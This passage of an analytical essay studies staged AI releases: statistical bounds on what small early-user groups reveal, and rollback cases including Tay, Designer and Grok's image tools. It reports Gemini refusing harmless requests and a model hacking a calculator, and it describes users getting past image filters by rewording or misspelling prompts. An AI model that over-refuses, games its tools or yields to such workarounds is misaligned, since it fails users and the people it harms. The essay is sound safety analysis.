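The method still has advantages over ordinary tests. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged about 5% of real conversations, a similar share of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of traditional tests. The audit would also have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. That was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so nobody can say how many others the audit would catch.

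However, the method is an incomplete substitute for watching misuse. The sample left out the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide have good reasons to use temporary chats or withhold that permission, and anyone who wants to automate a scam would probably use the API. The grading also records what the model does rather than what the user intends, so it counts a forbidden answer given to a curious teenager but misses a polite business letter written for a fraudster.

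Rare events are another problem. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

Above all, developers cannot rely on the method to predict misuse that a new capability makes possible. It replays old conversations, and people tend not to ask a model for things they know it can't do. If a developer gave its chatbot the ability to make phone calls, the old conversations would contain few if any attempts to have it call a victim and impersonate a bank, so replaying them would show very little about this kind of fraud. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when models' capabilities change suddenly. They also simulate only one reply at a time. In early experiments they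 gained nothing meaningful from simulating more, but a single reply cannot show how a determined user adapts after a refusal.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, while changes in what users asked contributed relatively little. That is encouraging for simulating successive models of a similar kind. But the method also needs records of an earlier deployment. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. WildChat also consists of real conversations, from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Simulation therefore can't fully replace deployment, because people still have to use a system first, but it lets a developer learn more from the last deployment and perhaps expose fewer people to failures in the next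 one.

### Whether staging is superfluous

*Staged release*, a post on an online forum, makes a different case against releasing models in stages. It argues that there is little need to make increases in capability more gradual, because a new model is rarely much more capable than those already available. It adds that a good developer would anyway use tests to find any dangerous capabilities, leave a margin in case the tests underestimated them, make its safeguards hard to defeat, and monitor for misuse. The post concludes that "staged release seems superfluous" if the developer does all of this well.

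The author did not think any developer was doing everything well yet, and expected staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Both points still seem important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings about dangerous capabilities, or that they could not rule out further tests showing a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate.

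The argument is also compatible with the premise about real use, because monitoring for misuse is a way of learning from real use. The disagreement is over whether the first users need to be a small group. For misuse such as medical spam, they probably don't. A developer who releases a model to everyone and monitors it well will find the spam and can respond before it has done much harm. Staging is more valuable when the first few cases could be severe, or when the developer doubts that its monitoring works. The author tentatively suggests that developers start without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out longer tasks, or else admit so few untrusted users that staff can watch them closely. One commenter agreed that a model doesn't need a staged release if it does little more than its predecessors and has no flaws that broader testing would find. But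 the developer has to know both things before release, and GPT-3's customers surprised OpenAI even though the company had studied misuse for years.

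## How much a small group of early users can reveal

If a developer opens a deployment stage to a few hundred people and sees no misuse, a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much the developer has learned. The calculation assumes ideal conditions, which real stages rarely meet.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of users who would misuse a system, and let the *n* people in a stage be a random sample of everyone who will eventually use it. Assume for now that the developer notices every case. Each person has a 1 − *p* chance of behaving well, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the developer can rule out any value of *p* at which it would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no misuse. The highest value it can't rule out satisfies

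(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers apply it to trials in which no patient had a side effect.

If 400 people use a system and none of them misuses it, the misuse rate could still be as high as 3/400, or 0.75%. Among 100 million users, that would be 750,000 people. The true number may be far lower, but a group of 400 is too small to show that.

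But developers don't notice every case. If the detection rate is *d*, the chance that a given user both misuses the system and gets noticed is *d* × *p*, so the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). If a developer notices half of all cases and sees no misuse among 400 users, it can only conclude that the rate is below 1.5%, which allows for 1.5 million misusers among 100 million users.

An early stage of deployment can be too small to include any rare misusers. If one user in 100,000 would misuse the system, a stage of 10,000 people has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 300,000 people. At the same rate, 100 million users would include about 1,000 misusers, which is a lot if they are attempting something serious.

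| Users in the stage | Highest misuse rate compatible with seeing none | Misusers among 100 million at that rate | Chance that the stage contains a misuser, if 1 user in 100,000 is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 750,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 | Over 99.9% |

(The second and third columns assume perfect detection.)

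The number *n* should count independent people, because other counts can easily make the evidence look stronger than it is. A single user who sends 10,000 harmless messages reveals the intentions of only one person. Fifty colleagues who join together and use the model for the same job also provide less evidence than 50 strangers. The bound covers only the length of the stage, so a fraudster who needs two months to make a scheme profitable will look innocent in a stage that lasts three weeks.

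Outsiders can rarely do this calculation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that seven developers disclose the stages of their releases, but no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Even some developers lack this information. IBM and Writer, which sell to other businesses, disclose that they don't have key information from those businesses about how intensively people use their models or for what purposes. Such a developer may have a very low detection rate even if it has many users.

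### Offenders who wait

The rule of three assumes that the people in a stage resemble the people who will come later. Developers usually choose early users in a way that makes this assumption false. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes a Google disclosure that describes a typical sequence. Testing may start inside the company, then move to trusted testers, and then to a small portion of users, such as subscribers to Gemini Ultra. Google may also open one country or language at a time, and it does additional testing before it admits anyone under 18. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but a developer trusts its testers because it expects them not to misuse the system, and people who pay for an expensive subscription under their own names are probably more law-abiding than average.

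Serious offenders also have good reasons to avoid a small early release. Staff may read a large share of the traffic and know who each user is. An offender who joins risks a ban and, worse for him, shows the developer a method that would have worked later, when there are more users and each is watched less closely. If he waits for general availability, he can hide among millions of users and open a new account whenever he loses one.

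If a share *w* of would-be misusers wait, the stage exposes only the remaining 1 − *w*, and the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d* × (1 − *w*)). With 400 users, a detection rate of one half and nine in ten misusers waiting, the developer can't rule out a misuse rate of 15%. A million users would lower the bound to 0.006%, or 6,000 people among 100 million. If all would-be misusers wait, the stage can't bound the misuse rate, however many users it includes. The developer also doesn't know *w* and can't estimate it from the stage.

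Some people will misuse a system at an early stage rather than wait. Spammers gain from acting before filters improve and competitors arrive, someone who wants to influence an election has a deadline, and many people misuse systems on impulse. But the people who do wait are probably those with the most to lose from discovery, and they tend to be the most capable. An early stage is therefore likely to overrepresent petty misuse, and a developer that tunes its monitoring to that misuse may be poorly prepared for the more capable people who waited.

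### A perfectly vetted group

If a developer selected 10,000 people it knew would never misuse its model, it would see no misuse, and the rule of three would put the misuse rate below 0.03%. That figure would be meaningless for the public, because the developer guaranteed the result when it chose the group.

The stage could still be useful. Honest users discover capabilities the developer didn't know about. A security engineer, for instance, might find that the model can turn a vague bug report into a working attack on her own test server. Honest users also run into weak safeguards by accident. If the model responds to an innocent request for a crime story with usable instructions for a crime, the developer can fix the problem before anyone looks for it on purpose.

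A perfectly vetted group is also ideal for measuring false alarms, because every alarm in it is false. If the monitoring flags 20 of the 10,000 users, then at the same rate it will flag about 200,000 innocent people among 100 million. If there are also 1,000 real misusers and the monitoring catches them all, only about one flag in 200 will be correct. A developer should know this before it starts closing accounts automatically.

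A developer whose vetting excluded everyone who would misuse the model could never learn from its early users how many people want to misuse it, what schemes those people would think of, or how they would respond to a refusal or a ban. It also couldn't measure its detection rate, because there would be no misuse to detect. Observing the group for longer wouldn't help. Real vetting is imperfect, so real groups reveal slightly more, but the better a developer vets its users, the less it learns about misuse from watching them. This also applies to the selected organisations that were the first to receive the restricted cyber models of 2026.

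### The DALL·E 2 preview

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 went from a preview with a few hundred users in April 2022 to general availability about five months later, and OpenAI published figures along the way. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *I’m waiting, and it’s true that in this summer will be released*, reproduces the breakdown of early users from OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI allowed up to 400 people: 200 employees, 25 researchers who were red teaming the system, 10 creatives and 165 "company friends", who included board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and family of staff.

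| Date (2022) | Who could use DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|
| April | Up to 400 trusted users, half of them OpenAI employees |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people from the waitlist each week |
| 20 July | 1 million people from the waitlist, invited over several weeks |
| September | Anyone who signed up; more than 1.5 million users by then |

The friends and family of OpenAI's staff were much less likely to include a professional disinformation agent than a random sample of the public. Even in a random sample, finding no violations among 400 people would only have suggested that the rate of misuse was below 0.75%.

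Some early users of DALL·E 2 broke the rules. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May. Of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of these flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* calculated that 450 of the 3 million images violated the rules. But OpenAI's percentage covered only images that someone had downloaded or shared, and it didn't publish how many there were. The number of confirmed violations was therefore at most 450, and it would be lower if users didn't download or share many of their images. The true number of violations could still be higher than 450, because the figures leave out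 any that OpenAI failed to flag. A violation was also not necessarily misuse, because the policy banned violent, adult and political content in general, and someone could have broken it with a crude joke. The figures are clearest about false alarms, since about 70% of the flags were not confirmed as violations.

The 3 million images also came from very few people. If the group still numbered about 400, they had made an average of 7,500 images each in under seven weeks, or more than 150 a day. By September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day, little more than one each. OpenAI had started charging for images beyond a free allowance, which explains part of the difference. Still, the early users were clearly enthusiasts. Their images tested OpenAI's filters thoroughly, but OpenAI could learn little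 from them about what a typical user would do.

OpenAI asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. Jang wrote that OpenAI believed this had been effective in limiting harm. It probably was, but the restriction also meant that OpenAI could learn little from the preview about what happens when fake photographs of people circulate, which was one of the main fears about the system. Michigan Public (2022) reported that OpenAI had guarded DALL·E closely because bad actors might use it for disinformation.

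OpenAI did make changes after the preview. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* credits early users with flagging sensitive and biased images, which helped the company design and evaluate a way to make pictures of people more diverse. The company also made its filters more accurate and began rejecting both uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of public figures. Honest users can provide lessons of this kind. OpenAI seems to have drawn on early users in the same way for the next version, since the *DALL·E 3 System Card* names their results as one source for the lists of blocked terms.

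OpenAI made its own confidence the condition for widening access. In May it hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained "confidence in our safety system", and in July it said that improvements had helped it gain that confidence. It did not say what flag rate or number of violations would have made it wait. If OpenAI kept to 1,000 new users a week, the preview still had fewer than 10,000 users when it announced that it would invite a million. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) also gave users full rights to sell their images from that day, so the new stage differed from the old one in both its size and what users could gain. Michigan Public reported that the expansion would be a significant test, with many researchers watching for abuse. That description seems accurate, since the million-user stage was the first that could have revealed rare misuse among ordinary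 people.

OpenAI didn't publish a flag rate in its July or September announcements. Comparing the rate among the friends who were its early users with the rate among a million strangers would have provided some of the best evidence available on whether a small early group is representative. In September, OpenAI said it had made its filters more robust and built new techniques to stop misuse, but it gave no example of a scheme that the larger stages had exposed.

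A preview can also affect people who aren't in it. In a document on the risks of DALL·E 2, quoted in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, OpenAI acknowledges that even a harmless preview might motivate others to invest more in similar technology by showing what the technology can do.

### What experts think of staged deployment

Experts have raised several of these problems. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to judge 27 ways of reducing risks from the largest AI models, and 76 (25%) completed the survey. The respondents worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For each measure, they rated on a five-point scale whether it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, and could explain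 their answers. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

One of the 27 measures was "deploying powerful models in stages". Respondents had to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator, so they were judging a better version of staged deployment than developers have usually practised.

Several respondents thought that staged deployment would help developers detect risks early, including unforeseen ones, and give them time to adapt their safeguards. Others objected that some risks only emerge at larger scales or with more diverse users, and that bad actors could wait for full deployment before attempting serious misuse. Some also mentioned that a stage could give false assurance if it missed something major. Uuk and colleagues summarise these comments without counting them, so it isn't clear how widely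 the experts shared each view. But the objection about waiting is strong even if only a few experts made it, because it follows from bad actors' incentives.

Staged deployment was not among the study's eight recommended priority measures. Respondents were more favourable to independent audits before release, which 62–87% of them considered effective, depending on the risk. They may still have thought staging useful, since a measure had to do well both in the ratings and in respondents' top tens to make the list. Their preference for work before release is in some tension with OpenAI's emphasis on learning from deployment. But only 7.9% of respondents came from industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the survey probably includes few people who have run a staged release. It also records opinions, and Uuk and colleagues call for data on how such measures change the rate of incidents.

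### Better ways to choose and test early users

The most direct remedy for an unrepresentative group is to admit people at random. For example, a developer could hold a lottery among everyone on its waitlist. The rule of three would then apply to people who join waitlists. These should include some impatient offenders, but patient offenders would still behave well or never sign up.

Users will find it harder to wait out a stage if they don't know they are in one. A company with 100 million users could quietly switch a random 1% of them to a new model. Fraudsters already using the old model would carry on as usual, and a million people is enough to reveal fairly rare misuse. Some experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues proposed such trials, known as A/B tests, though to measure the effects of models in general. But like replaying old conversations, this method reveals little about how people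 would misuse a new ability they don't yet know about. It also raises questions about consent.

Developers can also make the later stages larger and increase their size more steadily. If a stage of *n* representative users has no misuse and detection is perfect, the misuse rate is at most about 3/*n*, so a further *m* users should include at most about 3*m*/*n* misusers. This limit depends only on the ratio between the sizes of the two stages. A developer that doubles its number of users should expect no more than about three misusers among the new ones, but one that adds a hundred times as many users as it already has, which is roughly what OpenAI did with DALL·E 2 in July 2022, could get about 300.

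However, a developer that starts with 400 users has to double the number 18 times to pass 100 million, which would take a year and a half at one doubling a month. Growing about tenfold each time needs only six steps, but allows for around 30 misusers at each step. The right pace depends on how much harm one misuser could do, since a developer can tolerate 30 spammers but not 30 people seeking help with a biological weapon. Steady growth has some value even when the stages reveal little, because it gives developers more time to monitor for problems, as Gipiškis and colleagues point out.

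A developer that hires ten people who understand fraud as adversarial testers doesn't have to wait for a rare fraudster to turn up among its early users, though it still won't learn how common fraud will be. Developers can also pay outsiders through bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Several of the experts surveyed considered bounties cost-effective, but some worried that bounties could teach people how to get around safeguards, and that they come too late for the gravest risks because they normally start after deployment.

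Testers would be especially useful for estimating the detection rate. A developer could have them run harmless imitations of scams during a live stage, without warning the staff who monitor it. If the staff noticed 10 of 40 imitations, the detection rate would be about 25%, and the upper limit on the misuse rate after 10,000 apparently clean users would be 0.12% instead of 0.03%. The estimated detection rate would still be optimistic if real scammers hide better than the testers, but it would be much better than having no estimate.

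*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose a model's early users instead of the developer, and make sure they come from a wide range of disciplines and parts of society. The report accepts that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and suggests the board partly as a way to reveal more of them. Testers chosen by the developer may also fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results, and having a board choose them would reduce that fear.

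This is a good way to broaden a group as narrow as the first users of DALL·E 2. Teachers, nurses and election officials would think of uses and harms that engineers and their friends would miss. But a board is likely to choose respectable people for the same reasons a developer does, and could hardly defend giving early access to a known fraudster. The board would still learn very little about how many people intend to misuse the model unless it reserved some places for strangers and filled them by lottery.

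## Taking features back after misuse appears

A developer that misses a kind of misuse while only small groups of users have access can still limit the damage if it can stop the misuse once somebody notices. Restricting a feature on a hosted service is technically easy, but developers have found it harder to choose a restriction that works and to impose it quickly.

### Kinds of rollback

The most drastic rollback is to withdraw the whole system. This ends good uses along with bad ones, which is a serious loss when the product is popular. Neither withdrawal nor any milder measure removes what users have already saved or posted elsewhere.

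Removing a single feature is a narrower response to misuse. If an image generator no longer edits uploaded photographs, nobody can use it to undress a classmate in a photo, however they word the request. But people can still make harmful images from text alone. The developer also has to remove the feature everywhere it is offered, which may include a website, an app and a social network.

Restricting a feature to paying or verified users puts off people who would misuse it on a whim. It also makes a banned account more expensive to replace, and may mean the developer has a name that police can request. But anyone who pays can still misuse the feature as before, and the developer now earns money from them.

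Tighter filters keep the feature open to everyone but block certain requests or outputs. They inconvenience honest users the least, but they are also the easiest measure to get around, because users can reword a blocked request.

### Tay, Midjourney and Microsoft Designer

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter. The chatbot learned partly from its conversations with users, who soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, sometimes by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch. The company had run user studies and stress tests beforehand, but said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Tay reappeared briefly a week later, which Microsoft said was an accident, and then went offline permanently.

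Midjourney stopped offering free trials of its image generator in late March 2023, days after fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and Pope Francis in a puffer jacket spread online. Some news reports connected the two events. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, said instead that people were opening throwaway accounts to get free images while the company was short of processors. By his account, the change was aimed at freeloading, which isn't misuse in the sense used here. Holz also said the free trial had never included the newest version. Anyone using that version was already paying, so ending the trial could have done little about the most convincing fakes.

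In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post reportedly got more than 47 million views before X removed it. 404 Media traced images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, Designer, and shared ways around its filters. Designer blocked Swift's plain name but let some variations through. Microsoft closed these loopholes within about a week. A Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, said he had warned the company the previous December about weaknesses in the underlying image model, though Microsoft disputed that his technique got past its own products' filters. In March, after Jones had shown reporters violent and sexual images from Microsoft's generator, the company blocked more terms. Microsoft acted quickly both times, but it was blocking wordings that outsiders had just publicised.

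In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in Gemini, its chatbot, because of flawed output rather than misuse. Users who asked for historical figures got implausible results, such as racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era, and Gemini refused some harmless requests. Google switched off images of people about three weeks after launching the feature and began restoring them in August. Most of these users did not want to cause harm, and none had a reason to work around the repair, so Google could check it by rerunning the prompts that had failed. A developer that repairs a filter against misuse can rerun the old prompts too, but the people it wants to stop will be writing new ones. The Gemini pause therefore shows that a company can switch off a prominent feature quickly, but it is little evidence of whether a fix for misuse will last.

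### Grok's image tools before December 2025

The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok got its image tools. X Corp. runs X, and PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.

Grok began generating images in August 2024, but only within X. In March 2025, xAI extended this to @Grok, an account on X that replies to other users in public. About a month later, people could also ask @Grok to edit existing images. A new model in July 2025 better preserved the face of the person in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December 2025, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures throughout X, including those that other people had posted.

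The misuse was publicly known long before the button was introduced. Maiberg (2025) reported it for 404 Media on 6 May in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, about a month after @Grok began editing images. A researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat had noticed users replying to women's photos with the request "remove her clothes". Newcombe wrote in Gizmodo that Grok rejected requests for full nudity but posted pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis, and that dozens of users seemed to be asking for them. Grok started to refuse these requests after the 404 Media report, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

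Up to this point, events roughly matched the argument for iterative deployment. A few dozen people misused a new feature, somebody noticed, and xAI tightened its filters while the numbers were still small. But xAI then gave Grok a better editing model and a much more convenient button, and the filters failed.

### Eleven days

X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they became aware on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, and began investigating that day. Given the refusals in May, they can only have meant the new wave. They blamed "adversarial users" who avoided the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". They introduced their first technical restrictions on 8 January, 11 days later.

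Most of the known images date from that gap. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by @Grok from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 posted in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women, which is about 200,000 for each day the feature stayed on.

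The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher figure. It classified about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised, including 101 images of children. Scaled up, that is about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. Allowing only for sampling error, the number of images of children would be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The group used a broad definition that included people in swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group also didn't look at the prompts, so its total mixes edits of real photographs with pictures generated from text alone.

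Other evidence suggests that a large share of the images were edits of real people. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 95% of mentions of @Grok were replies to somebody else's post and 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. These estimates are inexact, but they were made separately, and each runs into the millions or implies a very high rate. X Corp. and xAI did not deny to the Privacy Commissioner that such images were present.

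xAI could have switched off @Grok's image editing on 28 December, just as Microsoft had switched off Tay within a day. The companies say they started sweeping X for violating posts immediately, and they suspended some accounts. Sweeps remove images one at a time, however, while @Grok was posting almost half a million a day. The Privacy Commissioner called the response insufficient and untimely. The delay may not have been an oversight. Indicator, a publication about online deception, cites a CNN report that the episode followed a meeting at which Musk had complained about the restrictions on Grok's image and video tools.

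### The successive restrictions

On 8 January, xAI limited image generation through @Grok to X's paying subscribers and blocked the account from answering prompts for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. The number of images dropped sharply. The payment rule applied only to the most public route, so people who didn't pay could still use the "Edit Image" button and Grok's own website and app.

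On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. The companies told the Privacy Commissioner that this also covered the website and app. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that @Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the app and website continued to generate sexual content in private. Euronews (2026) reported that tests by AI Forensics found the same problem. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) reports that, in early February, Reuters journalists could still get sexualised images of people without their consent. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* adds that the journalists got these images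 even after saying that the subjects had not consented.

The restrictions did have some effect on X itself. AI Forensics found in an update that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The drop came before or just as the second set of restrictions took effect, so the first set probably caused most of it. X Corp. claimed in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but the Privacy Commissioner could not tell what total had halved, and xAI supplied no figures for the website and app.

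xAI tightened access again in the spring. It barred people without a subscription from generating images in the app's main image section, and said it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform.

Meanwhile, existing images kept circulating. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. By early March, X Corp. had removed 126 posts in response to reports from users in Canada. Reporting is slow because it depends on victims finding the pictures. A US law requiring platforms to take down such imagery within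 48 hours of a complaint did not apply until May, and Indicator doubted that it would cover bikini pictures.

### What regulators did

Some governments cut off access themselves. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three restored access by 1 February, after promises of new safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the Brazilian lawmaker Erika Hilton wanted X's AI functions disabled until the authorities had investigated. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before X introduced broader restrictions. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that outside pressure influenced X's decision.

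In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X Corp. and xAI had broken privacy law, and recommended that they suspend Grok's image model on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend the model, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics on their safeguards. These should eventually provide better evidence than anything published so far. The Commissioner regarded the matter as unresolved.

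Ofcom said in October 2026 that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with the law. It cannot investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. But it persuaded the company to block people with British internet addresses from using that service to generate or view pornography. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December, when a European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce the ones it had.

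### The cases compared

The table counts Grok twice, because xAI had to respond to the same misuse on two occasions.

| Case | Release to first reported misuse | Report to developer's response | Who raised the alarm | Whether the fix held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Hours | Less than a day | Users and press | Yes, because Microsoft withdrew the system |
| Midjourney (2023) | Days, for the newest version | About a week | Press, over fake images; the company, over throwaway accounts | It did not affect the paid version |
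| Designer (2024) | About nine months after opening to everyone | About a week | Press | Partly; Microsoft had to block more terms in March |
| Grok (May 2025) | About a month | Weeks at most | A Bellingcat researcher and press | No |
| Grok (December 2025) | Four or five days | 11 days | Users, victims, press and regulators | Partly on X, poorly on the app and website |

Every developer here changed its hosted product within weeks, but only Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay clearly ended the misuse. The sample is small and skewed toward failures, since reporters would not cover a quiet fix that worked. Still, these cases suggest that a quick response is a poor measure of success, and that outsiders should test a restriction after the developer announces it. In Grok's case, only such tests revealed that the app did not behave as the companies said it did.

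Outsiders also reported the misuse in all five rows, which they could do because the results were public. Nobody outside a company would see a chatbot help a fraudster write letters, so a developer that relies on press reports to decide when to roll back a feature will miss most misuse of that kind.

### Whether a smaller stage would have shown the problem

Microsoft opened Tay to the public all at once. It released Designer in stages, with a waiting list from October 2022 to April 2023, but the Swift images appeared long after the waiting list ended. xAI added Grok's image tools one at a time over 16 months, which resembles a staged release by feature.

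xAI apparently did little to assess one step before taking the next. The Privacy Commissioner found that X Corp. had written a privacy assessment for the image model of December 2024 and did not update it for the July 2025 model until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but not @Grok, on the grounds that the account was only "an alternative means of access" to functions that already existed. It rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. Vergnolle adds that none of X's three annual reports on risks to its users, which European law requires, mentioned Grok.

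xAI's reasoning about @Grok is tempting for any developer that releases by feature, and it was wrong. The underlying function was the same, but a private picture had become a public reply beneath the victim's own post, where other users could see it and copy the request. The button then removed most of the remaining effort. A developer can add nothing to what its model is able to do and still change how people misuse it.

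If xAI had first given the button to 1% of X's users and had staff review the images, it would almost certainly have learned that people would use the button this way. Even if only one image in a hundred had been a sexualised edit, a random sample of 1,000 would have had a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one, and the actual share in late December was far higher. xAI would have learned less about the eventual volume. The rule of three applies to a fixed misuse rate, but here people imitated each other, and output rose 14-fold after one post by the platform's owner. After a quiet trial, xAI might have concluded, as it seems to have done in May, that a better filter would be enough.

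A closed trial would probably not have exposed the attack on Tay, because the attackers wanted an audience and a private chatbot has none. It would only have kept the public from seeing the result. By contrast, a tester could have found Designer's loophole by misspelling some famous names before Microsoft released the tool.

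## Harms that cannot be undone

xAI could restrict Grok's image tools, but it could not recall the pictures people had already saved. The argument for iterative deployment tolerates some harm during a stage, as long as the harm is small and the developer can stop it. With some kinds of misuse, however, the first few cases may do most of the damage, or the damage may continue after the developer withdraws the system.

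### Kinds of irreversibility

Some harms, such as death, are permanent. The circulation of an intimate image can't be undone either, because anyone with a copy can post it again after a platform deletes it. Other harms are partly reversible. A bank can sometimes refund a victim of fraud, and a company with good backups can recover from an attack that destroys its files, though it can't get stolen data back from the thieves.

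A release can be irreversible even if nobody has yet used it to do harm, such as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

A deployment stage can also reveal a method that others can copy. Someone who finds a wording that gets past a model's safeguards can share it, and it may work on other companies' models too. The developer can ban that person and repair its own model, but it can't make the wording secret again. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that competitors may also reverse-engineer a released model or use distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A competitor can copy a model's abilities this way without copying its safeguards.

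Keeping the weights private prevents an irreversible release, but users of a hosted model can still do permanent harm or spread a dangerous method.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked on a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop a wilderness whose future value was uncertain. The owner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but can't restore it after developing it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more makes preservation more valuable, even to someone who cares only about the average outcome. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

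Suppose the full release of an AI system would bring a benefit of 1, but there is a 10% chance that the system is harmful and its release would also do harm of 20. Releasing it now is worth 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 on average, and withholding it forever is worth 0. If research could establish for certain whether the system was harmful, the developer could wait for the result and release the system only if it was safe. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 on average.

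But this reasoning favours waiting only if the developer can learn while it waits. Supporters of iterative deployment say that developers discover much misuse only through real use. If they are right, a developer that withholds a system will learn little about its misuse, and has to risk some harm to learn more.

### A worked example

Now let the developer of the same system learn about the danger only by opening a first stage. The stage yields a share *f* of the full benefit *B*. If the system is harmful, which has probability *p*, the stage causes a share *s* of the full harm *H* and has a probability *d* of revealing the danger, in which case the developer stops. The expected value of staging is

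*fB* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *pd*)*B* − *pH*[*s* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)]

The first term is the benefit of the stage. The second is the benefit of the wider release, which goes ahead unless the developer discovers a danger. The third is the expected harm. A harmful system causes a share *s* of its harm during the stage, and the rest only if the stage doesn't reveal the danger.

In this formula, *d* is the chance that the developer learns of the danger at all. It depends on the detection rate but can be much higher. If a stage contains ten independent cases of misuse and the developer has a 15% chance of noticing each, *d* is about 80%.

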